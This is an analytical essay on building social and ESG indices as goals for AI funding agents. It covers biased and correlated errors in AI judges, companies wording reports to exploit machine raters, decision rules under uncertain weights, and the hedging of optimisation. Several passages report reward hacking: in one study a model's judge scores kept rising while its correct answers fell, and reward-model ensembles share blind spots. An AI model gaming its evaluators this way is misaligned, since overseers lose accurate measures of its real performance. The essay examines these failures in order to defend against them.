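Language models that act as judges are easier to compare, because many of them can score the same items. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used 12 judges to score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. On the 977 Portuguese essays, which were scored from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, even though every judge's scores had a similar correlation with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56).

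A judge's strictness doesn't affect the ranking when that judge scores everything, but it matters when there is a pass mark or when different judges score different items. Newer versions of the same models also differed from older ones by up to 133 points. That would be 1.3 points on the 0-to-10 scale used for Clinic, School and Forest, where Clinic leads School by only 0.6 when health is weighted at 0.4. If a developer updated the judge halfway through a funding round, the agent might choose a programme only because the new version had scored it.

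An operator can correct for strictness by comparing a judge's scores with human scores on a small sample. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to achieve most of the error reduction possible with this correction. In the worst case, the correction cut the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. It did not settle disagreements about particular essays.

Asking a judge to score the same essay several times made the result more stable but not more accurate. The added stability is still useful because a judge's ratings of the same answer can vary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated the same answers ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that answer. Most ratings were close to the top of the scale, so even small changes could alter the ranking.

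AI judges also show the halo effect, a version of which appears among the raters who produce ESG ratings. When AI judges score essays, for example, a high score for grammar tends to go with an undeservedly high score for argument. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that the effect was at least as strong in AI judges as in trained human raters, but when people and AI judges used the same scoring scheme, no AI judge showed a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human raters. The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI judges are more prone to the effect than people, and nobody seems to have measured it in AI-made ESG scores.

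The halo effect is easier to reduce in AI judges than in human analysts, who can't forget a company's excellent safety record when they score its lobbying. Scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the effect in AI judges, because each request left out the judge's other scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests for the same reason.

### Agreement without accuracy

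If AI raters mostly make the same mistakes, they will agree closely and still be inaccurate. Write each rater's score as

S = V + c + e

where V is the real value, c an error that all the raters share and e an error particular to one rater. If the three are independent, the correlation between two raters is

(Var(V) + Var(c)) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(c) + Var(e))

The shared error raises this correlation just as the real value does, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing raters. The table shows two invented groups of raters, with the variance of V set at 1. In the first group, c is always zero and e has a variance of 0.85, which matches the average correlation between ESG agencies' ratings. In the second, c has a variance of 1 and e only 0.1.

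| Group of raters | Correlation between two raters | One rater's correlation with real value | Average of six raters' correlation with real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The second group looks far more reliable, but each of its raters is slightly less accurate. Averaging barely improves its scores, though it greatly improves the first group's. An operator who replaced six disagreeing agencies with six AI raters could therefore eliminate almost all the disagreement but get less accurate scores.

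Real language models do share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which comes to 2.2 here. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one item that everyone got wrong.

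Majority votes have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority often chose a different answer.

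Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In other research, human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but other models will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

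Some errors that AI raters share come from judging by appearances. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI judges' and people's ratings of how wordy a model was. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the length of the model's responses, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges also tended to agree with models' descriptions of themselves, which people's ratings of the same responses did not support. If AI raters accept companies' descriptions of themselves as readily, adding more raters of this kind won't correct the error.

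AI raters may also share opinions about ESG itself. Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave ten models two surveys that human investors had already answered. On a scale of 0 to 4, the models rated the financial importance of environmental and social issues at 2.84 on average, compared with 2.29 for fund managers. The models' forecasts of long-term returns had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, compared with four to five points for ordinary investors. Some of this uniformity comes from having every model answer in the same assigned role.

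Bush, Aksoy and colleagues, in *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, found marked differences between five models on other sustainability questionnaires. For example, GPT's answers expressed doubt that AI and sustainability were compatible, while LLaMA's were extremely optimistic. Models can evidently give similar answers about green investing but different ones about sustainability more broadly.

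A view shared by language models can spread to human raters. Li and Yu examined more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024, using software to detect text written by AI. After analysts began using language models, they became more likely to recommend companies with high ESG scores. The analysts chose when to start, so other changes may have contributed. If ESG agencies' analysts respond in the same way, the agencies' errors will become more alike, and buying a second rating will be less useful.

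### Reports written for machines

Companies were adapting their reports to machines before today's language models existed. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and co-authors estimated how often computers downloaded American companies' financial filings. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily. In 2011 two researchers published a list of words that count as negative in finance, which gave software a better way to measure a filing's tone. Companies with many machine readers then reduced their use of those words relative to negative words that weren't on the list.

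Nobody seems to have published a similar study of sustainability reports written for language models, though companies are able to write such reports and have a reason to. Li and Yu cite evidence that companies increasingly use language models to draft public filings. A company can also ask a model to score a draft, revise it and repeat until the score stops rising. The company would then be searching for the rater's errors, as an agent does when it optimises a flawed index.

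Such a search might find ways to exploit the known weaknesses of AI raters. Yang and Chen's system treated a plan as something already done, so a company might gain by wording its plans as if they were results. Earlier research cited in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges favour long, fluent and confident answers and text they wrote themselves. A company might therefore get a higher score by drafting its report with the same model that its rater uses.

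### Checking claims against other evidence

A rater can guard against clever wording by comparing a company's claims with data that the wording can't change. Bose and Bouraoui (2026), in *The Price of Greenwashing*, did this with American companies' greenhouse gas emissions. They trained a program to predict the emissions a company reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency from its size, profits, investment, debt and market valuation. They then calculated the shortfall

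D = max(0, (predicted emissions − reported emissions) ÷ margin of error)

Of 319 observations, 59.6% had a shortfall. Companies with larger shortfalls had lower valuations and profits the following year, which Bose and Bouraoui interpret as the market punishing deception.

The evidence for deception is weak. The program was trained on the same reported emissions that it checks, so it can't detect under-reporting that most companies share. It also doesn't use industry as an input, so it would predict similar emissions for a software company and a steelmaker with similar finances. The software company's lower emissions would then look like under-reporting, even if it reported them accurately.

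The margins of error are also wide, ranging from 5.6 million tonnes for small companies to 271 million for large ones, while the median company emits 0.9 million. A company with predicted emissions of 5 million tonnes could report zero and stay within the margin. In a test on companies the program hadn't seen, about 94% were within their margins, so most of the 59.6% probably were too. A few very large polluters also pull the average far above the median, so a program that predicts averages will overestimate the emissions of most honest companies.

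The link with later valuations may be partly built into the method. The program uses a company's earlier valuation to predict its emissions, and it tends to predict lower emissions for very highly valued companies. Those companies therefore tend to have smaller shortfalls and also to stay highly valued. The comparison doesn't adjust for earlier valuations, so it could show a penalty even if every company told the truth. The result for profits is more convincing because it adjusts for earlier profits, but companies can still honestly report unusually low emissions for many reasons.

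The check could still help a regulator choose which companies to inspect, if the regulator treated a shortfall as a reason to look rather than as proof. The check would also have to predict emissions from industry data, because a company can't lower that prediction by rewriting its sustainability report.

Quinn and colleagues had better evidence, because they knew what had really happened. Their AI judge read transcripts of agents handling customer-service requests and decided whether each agent had succeeded. The customer database showed whether the agent had, for example, made the booking it confirmed. With general criteria, the judge passed 17.3% of the failed tasks. Quinn and colleagues then had a program rewrite the criteria to match the known outcomes of other transcripts, which lowered the share to 11.5%.

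That is a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half, and the difference comes from only three transcripts. The judge's overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The judge was also a small model, so these rates are weak evidence of how the best current judges perform. The method is still promising for social indices, because a false pass can direct money to a programme that achieves nothing. A funder would need a set of programmes with known results to learn from, which usually means paying for control groups.

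## Setting goals that do not depend on one set of weights

Even with more accurate scores, an operator would have to decide how many tonnes of carbon must be saved to make up for a child's lost year of school. An operator who can't defend any single answer can still give an AI agent a usable goal, for example by using a range of weights, a minimum standard or a vote. Every such method still requires a value judgement, but some of these judgements are easier to defend than others.

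### Acting where all reasonable weights agree

Some programmes can be ranked without choosing weights. One programme dominates another if it scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. The dominant programme then has the higher index under any positive weights. None of Clinic, School and Forest dominates another. None of them dominates even Leaflets, which scores 3 on every attribute, because each has at least one score below 3.

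Agreement becomes easier once people rule out extreme weights. Suppose everyone accepts that each weight should lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Programme A then ranks above programme B if

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) > 0 for every permitted set of weights

where aᵢ and bᵢ are their scores on attribute i. The sum is linear in the weights, so the agent only needs to check the most extreme sets. Clinic's lead over Leaflets is smallest when carbon has a weight of 0.5 and health 0.2, and it is still 0.2 points. School and Forest also beat Leaflets throughout the range, but the order of Clinic, School and Forest still depends on the weights.

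The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Amartya Sen defended such orderings in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). People who disagree about exact weights may still agree on many comparisons, and a partial ordering includes only those comparisons.

An operator will find less agreement among indices about options that score well on some dimensions and badly on others. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, ranked ten fictitious countries by 17 methods. One country came in the top three under 16 methods, and another came in the bottom three under all 17. But a country with good social scores and the worst environmental ones ranked from first to last, depending on the method. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) found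 something similar in real data on countries' AI development. The United States, China and Singapore held the same positions in all but one of the rankings it compared, but changing the weights could reorder other countries.

Charitable programmes are designed to improve some outcomes more than others, as a clinic is designed to improve health. A partial ordering will therefore help an agent reject weak proposals more often than it will help the agent choose between good ones.

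For the choices that remain, Sen distinguished between an option that is at least as good as every other and one that is merely not worse than any other, which he called maximal. With weights between 0.2 and 0.5, Clinic, School and Forest are all maximal. The agent can fund any of them without making a choice that everybody would reject, but its operator has to tell it how to choose among them.

If education has a weight of 0.3, Clinic beats Forest whenever health's weight is above about 0.35. An AI system could also ask a committee only whether health's weight should be above or below that figure, which is easier than agreeing on an exact weight.

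### The worst case and the largest regret

An agent that must act without an answer can look for a choice that does tolerably well under all the permitted weights. The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest index is highest. The least-regret rule compares each option with the best one available under the same weights, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest:

Regret of A = max over permitted w of [best index under w − A's index under w]

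Suppose one weight is 0.4 and the other two are 0.3, but nobody knows which attribute should get the 0.4. The table also includes an even split of the budget, on the assumption that a third of the money does a third of the good.

| Choice | Health at 0.4 | Education at 0.4 | Carbon at 0.4 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| School | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
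| Forest | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Even split | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

The even split wins under both rules, although it is never the best choice under any single set of weights. But if a clinic needs a minimum budget to open, splitting the money could leave three projects unfinished.

Both rules are very sensitive to the range of weights. If the operator allows any weights, including all the weight on one attribute, each programme's worst score is its lowest score on any single attribute: 1 for Clinic, 2 for School and Forest, and 3 for Leaflets. Leaflets also has the smallest regret of the four. An operator who tried to be completely neutral would therefore rank Leaflets above every other single programme, although it comes last whenever all the weights are between 0.2 and 0.5.

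The least-regret rule can also be manipulated. Suppose the agent has to fund a single programme, so that School and Forest tie with a largest regret of 0.7. Someone then submits a fourth proposal, which scores 3 on health, 0 on education and 10 on carbon. Its index is 4.9 when carbon has the larger weight, so School's largest regret rises to 0.8 and Forest wins. The new proposal also has a largest regret of 0.8, so it isn't funded. If it had scored 10 on health, 3 on education and 0 on carbon, School would have won instead. The worst-case rule can't be manipulated this way, because a programme's worst score doesn't depend on which other programmes apply.

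### Floors

A floor is a minimum level of an attribute, and gains elsewhere cannot make up for falling below it. Da Silva Vieira and co-authors include such limits among seven conditions for a good index of well-being. Once an indicator crosses its limit, that indicator alone should cap the total score. A plain average can't do this, and a geometric mean does it only when a score reaches zero. In their example, the geometric mean put two countries in joint last place, one with zeros on the environment and one with zeros on social needs. The scores did not show which limit each country had broken, so the researchers recommend setting limits explicitly.

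Floors are most useful for attributes that an agent would otherwise run down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system, for example, ended with no content diversity or community well-being and total welfare of 14.1. If the designers had required at least 3 points of each neglected attribute, the system would have stopped at 6.4 for both revenue and engagement, with total welfare of 18.8 out of a possible 20. A rough floor would have recovered most of the loss, but only if the designers had thought of the missing attributes and could measure them.

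A floor also does harm if the agent applies it to each programme separately. If the agent required every programme to score at least 3 on every attribute, it would reject Clinic, School and Forest and fund Leaflets. The even split scores at least 4 on every attribute, so it makes more sense to apply the floor to the whole portfolio.

Floors don't remove weights altogether. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a system whose decisions affect many people, each with a weight wₙ in the total. They prove that maximising the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum gives the same result as maximising it with adjusted weights

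wₙ + ηₙ

where ηₙ is zero unless person n would otherwise fall below the minimum. The operator states the outcome that people are entitled to, and the mathematics supplies whatever weight achieves it. This is easier to explain to the public than a list of weights, but it can hide a very high price.

Wojtowicz and co-authors tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. When the system maximised total welfare, some people did worse than if it had picked answers at random. A floor prevented that, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. An operator should therefore check how much each floor lowers average welfare before making it absolute.

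### Rival raters or one official index

Another option is to keep several measures of the same thing. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2025) argue for this in *Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance*, using a model of a manager whose bonus depends on ESG scores. In the model, disagreement between rating agencies makes the scores harder to game.

Suppose a company can either cut its emissions or, for the same money, move its dirtiest production to a supplier. One agency counts only the company's own emissions and gives 2 points for the cut and 3 for the move. Another also counts suppliers' emissions and gives 2 points for the cut and none for the move. A manager paid on the first agency's score will move the production, but one paid on the average of the two scores will cut emissions, because the cut averages 2 points and the move averages 1.5.

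In the model, the manager spends y on social projects, and agency j gives a score of

mⱼ = y(η + ζⱼ)

Here η is the good that each pound actually does, and ζⱼ is agency j's error. The manager knows the error when deciding what to spend, and so overspends where the score is easy to raise and underspends where it is hard. If N agencies make independent errors of equal variance, the variance of their average error is 1/N of a single agency's, so the distortion shrinks towards zero as N grows.

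One official index would therefore have to be much better than the scores it replaced. If it replaced N independent scores, its precision (one divided by the error variance) would have to be more than N times that of each score. Chaigneau adds in *The Hidden Risk in ESG Harmonization*, a Smith School of Business essay for a general audience, that a single official measure gives every chief executive a clear target.

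An extra score can also make matters worse. In an example Chaigneau and Sahuguet calculate, two agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.54, and adding the second agency does harm if its typical error is more than about a third larger than the first's. The company's board can't simply ignore the bad score, because investors use it to price the shares and the manager's pay depends on the share price. An operator who writes an AI agent's goal, however, can leave a bad measure out.

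Supporters of harmonisation argue that disagreement makes companies hard to compare and lets them quote whichever rating flatters them. Some disagreement also has nothing to do with independent judgement about a company. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, find that 30% of the differences in industry-level ESG scores come from how agencies sort companies into industries and choose peers for comparison. A company that looks clean beside steelmakers may look dirty beside software firms. Kim and co-authors want agencies to harmonise these groupings.

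In Rudkin's model of investment funds, disagreement between agencies discourages the improvements that every agency rewards. Rudkin concludes that convergence between agencies raises welfare if those improvements are valuable enough to society.

The two models reach different conclusions because they describe different incentives. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, the manager is judged on all the scores at once, so fooling one agency gains the manager little. In Rudkin's, funds can concentrate on the agency their own investors care about, and disagreement between agencies makes that more profitable. An operator who wants to benefit from rival measures should therefore make every measure count and never let the agent, or the organisations it funds, choose between them.

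No one has tested either model directly against what managers do. On present evidence, the most defensible policy is to harmonise the facts and peer groups that agencies use, while leaving agencies free to judge them differently. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) similarly recommends that regulators enforce transparent methods so that agencies compete.

### What happens when the measures share errors

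Developers of language models have tried the same remedy. They train several reward models instead of one and combine the scores, which gives some experimental evidence on how well rival measures resist gaming.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built 25 reward models for each task and model size. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random starting points and the order and choice of training text, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models built from different language models scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

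Averaging the scores of five reward models worked better than relying on one, and worked best when the five came from different starting models. The worst-case rule, which takes the lowest of the five scores, did less well than the other ways of combining them. Even the best ensembles had blind spots that all their members shared. Systems trained for factual summaries wrote very short ones, systems trained for good summaries wrote long ones, and assistants fell into stock formats.

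*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper from Apple, explains both results. A language model trained on a large enough ensemble of reward models does as well as one trained on the true goal if the reward models' errors average out to zero, but adding more reward models doesn't help if they share errors.

A panel of judges can do worse than its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the majority vote of nine AI judges was right on 77.7% of one set of 1,000 questions, while the best single judge was right on 84.2%. On another set, the judges were wrong in about 9% of the cases where all nine agreed. The paper also tested more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

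Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested six rules for picking one of 32 answers to a school mathematics problem. A plain average of five judges picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. No other rule was clearly better. The answers came from a very small model that was rarely right, which made the task unusually hard.

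These results weaken Chaigneau and Sahuguet's case without refuting it. Their argument depends on agencies making independent errors, and ESG agencies that buy the same data or use the same language models won't do that. Counting agencies is therefore a poor way to judge how well a set of measures resists gaming. An operator would do better with a company's own report, a satellite image and a survey of people living nearby than with three AI systems' readings of the report.

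### Letting the affected people set the weights

This leaves open who should choose the weights. If an agent spends public money, the people it affects have a good claim to choose them.

The OECD's Better Life Index lets every visitor to its website set their own weights for the dimensions of well-being. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) looks for the weights that rank a chosen country as high as possible on the index. Letting people choose their own weights avoids a single official ranking, but a collective decision still requires combining those weights in some way.

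Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this can't always go well. Suppose there are at least three options. Arrow's theorem holds that no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B;
- the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two;
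- no single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose one resident ranks Clinic first, then School, then Forest. A second ranks School first, then Forest, then Clinic, and a third ranks Forest first, then Clinic, then School. Two of the three prefer Clinic to School, two prefer School to Forest, and two prefer Forest to Clinic, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

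The theorem means that no rule works perfectly in every case, but many real cases are easier. If the three residents instead hold the weights used above, with one putting 0.4 on health, one on education and one on carbon, School beats each rival by two votes to one. Majority voting also avoids circles when people's views line up along a single scale, such as how much to spend.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules based solely on rankings. Averaging the residents' weights also uses the strength of their preferences, so the theorem does not apply, but somebody then has to decide that one person's 0.4 means the same as another's. A group can also give up on a complete ranking. If it ranks A above B only when everyone does, it meets all of Arrow's other conditions and produces a partial ordering like Sen's.

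A more practical problem is that residents may lie about their weights. The average of the three residents' weights is one third for each attribute, which produces a tie. If the resident who favours carbon claims to care about nothing else, the average weights become 0.23, 0.23 and 0.53, and Forest beats School by 5.7 to 3.6. Taking the median of each reported weight would have stopped this exaggeration from working. But in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under any voting rule that doesn't use chance, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences if at least three outcomes can win and nobody is a dictator.

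Wojtowicz and co-authors get round part of this by changing what people vote on. They treat alignment, the task of making an AI system act on people's preferences, as a choice among the effects the system could have. Suppose the system repeatedly has to choose between two options. Its impact is

ψ = average of α × (p − ½)

where α lists the differences between the two options on each attribute, and p is the probability that the system picks the first. A person's welfare, compared with a system that picks at random, is the weighted sum of the entries in ψ, using that person's own weights.

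If the system always prefers Clinic to Forest, for instance, α is 7 for health, 1 for education and −8 for carbon, and ψ is half of α. The resident who favours health gains 0.35 and the one who favours carbon loses 0.4. A system's possible impacts together form a convex shape with flat sides, and finding the best one for any set of weights is a standard linear optimisation problem. The floors described above cut off part of the shape.

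This makes it possible to check which voting rules reward lying. One rule that doesn't takes a vote on each choice the system will face and counts only which side each person is on, so exaggerating has no effect. Another picks a person at random for each choice and does what that person would do. Wojtowicz and co-authors show that a single model can match the average effect of this lottery, either exactly or as closely as desired.

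These rules keep people honest but can reduce total welfare, because they ignore how strongly people feel. If 99 people slightly prefer a new road and one would lose their home, the lottery will almost always choose the road. In theory, the lottery's welfare loss has no limit. In data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving-car dilemmas, the losses were limited because minorities with strong preferences rarely faced indifferent majorities.

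The results depend on the assumptions that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known attributes and that the designers know which choices the system will face. They also leave open who sets the rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already make this decision without announcing it. Under the paper's assumptions, a language model trained on many people's pooled comparisons acts on average as if it picked a random contributor for each question, so people who supply more comparisons have more influence.

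Da Silva Vieira and co-authors say that methods involving the public make trade-offs explicit but need a lot of resources and are hard to repeat regularly across countries. Some affected people, including future generations, can't take part, so minimum standards may protect them better than votes.

### Pursuing the index less hard

However the operator arrives at a goal, the agent will find more of its flaws the harder it searches. Developers of language models usually limit this with a penalty on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. The best model under such a penalty gives an answer with a probability proportional to

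original probability × e^(r/λ)

where r is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer becomes e^(1/λ) times as likely relative to correctly scored ones. That is 2.7 times when λ is 1, 7.4 times when λ is 0.5, and 148 times when λ is 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between training on a flawed reward and training on the true goal grows exponentially in the same way. A modest relaxation of the penalty can therefore turn a tolerable error into a serious one.

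An agent choosing between grant proposals can use a simpler limit. It picks at random from the best 1% instead of funding the top proposal, a method Jessica Taylor named quantilisation in 2016. In the index with rare huge mistakes, one score in 10,000 is badly wrong, so about ten of 100,000 options are mistakes. An agent that picks the top score gets an expected real value of zero. An agent that picks at random from the top 1,000 has a 1% chance of choosing a mistake, and its expected real value is about 2.64.

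When the index's errors are normally distributed and as large as the real differences, picking the top score gives 3.10 and picking from the best 1% gives only 1.88. An operator should accept this loss as insurance when a few scores could be wildly wrong and nobody can check them.

### Keeping some measures out of the goal

An agent can't be expected to reveal that its own index has stopped tracking social welfare, since the index will still be rising. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from the judgements of several other models. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the share of correct answers fell while the judges' scores kept rising. The researchers noticed because they had kept the correct answers out of the training goal.

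Afrin and Shihab prove that such an outside check is necessary, because the judges' own scores can't reveal an error they all share. But a check has its own errors. When Afrin and Shihab used two further AI judges from different model families as checks, the two had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions. An AI judge is therefore a poor check on other AI judges in tasks without a clear right answer, where it would be most useful.

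For a jobs programme, the goal might be the number of people in work after six months, and the held-out measure might be a survey of their income and health two years later. A funder could also compare a random sample of programmes with control groups. These checks are slow and costly, and they take money away from programmes.

A held-out measure also becomes less useful over time. If the operator discards every version of the agent that does badly on the survey, the remaining versions will be those that suit the survey, and the survey gradually becomes part of the goal. The measure stays useful for longer if the operator uses it to decide when to stop and investigate, and replaces it from time to time.

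### Delay has victims

One objection to all these precautions is that somebody has to decide. Refusing to weight health against carbon is itself a choice, because the budget is still either spent on something or left unspent.

In May 2025 the United Nations Secretary-General appointed a group of experts to recommend measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP). Their report, *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), proposes a dashboard of indicators. Bizikova and Adhikari note that the group couldn't agree on a single headline figure. According to the United Nations (2026), views remain divided over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single composite index. Bizikova and Adhikari also describe the worry that policymakers will keep using GDP unless they get an equally simple alternative. If policymakers do keep using GDP, leaving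 the new indicators unweighted would in effect give them a weight close to zero.

If an agent with a budget funds nothing until people agree on the weights, it scores zero in the meantime, and its regret can be as high as 4.8. Funding Clinic, School or Forest would lead to a regret of at most 0.8, a sixth as much. Suppose the agent could fund Clinic now, or wait a year to learn that carbon deserved the larger weight and then fund Forest. Waiting would lose 4.0 points in the first year and gain 0.8 in each later year, so it would take five more years to break even. Even then, patients who needed the clinic in the first year would have gone without it.

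The case for waiting is even weaker if the agent can fund Clinic now and switch later. Delay makes more sense when a decision is hard to reverse, such as flooding a valley for a dam, or when the missing information concerns whether a programme does harm. Disagreement about weights alone is rarely a good enough reason to delay.

The objection strongly supports giving the agent a deadline and a default before it starts. It gives much less support to maximising one contested set of weights, because splitting the money evenly among the programmes that meet the minimum thresholds would also distribute it on time.
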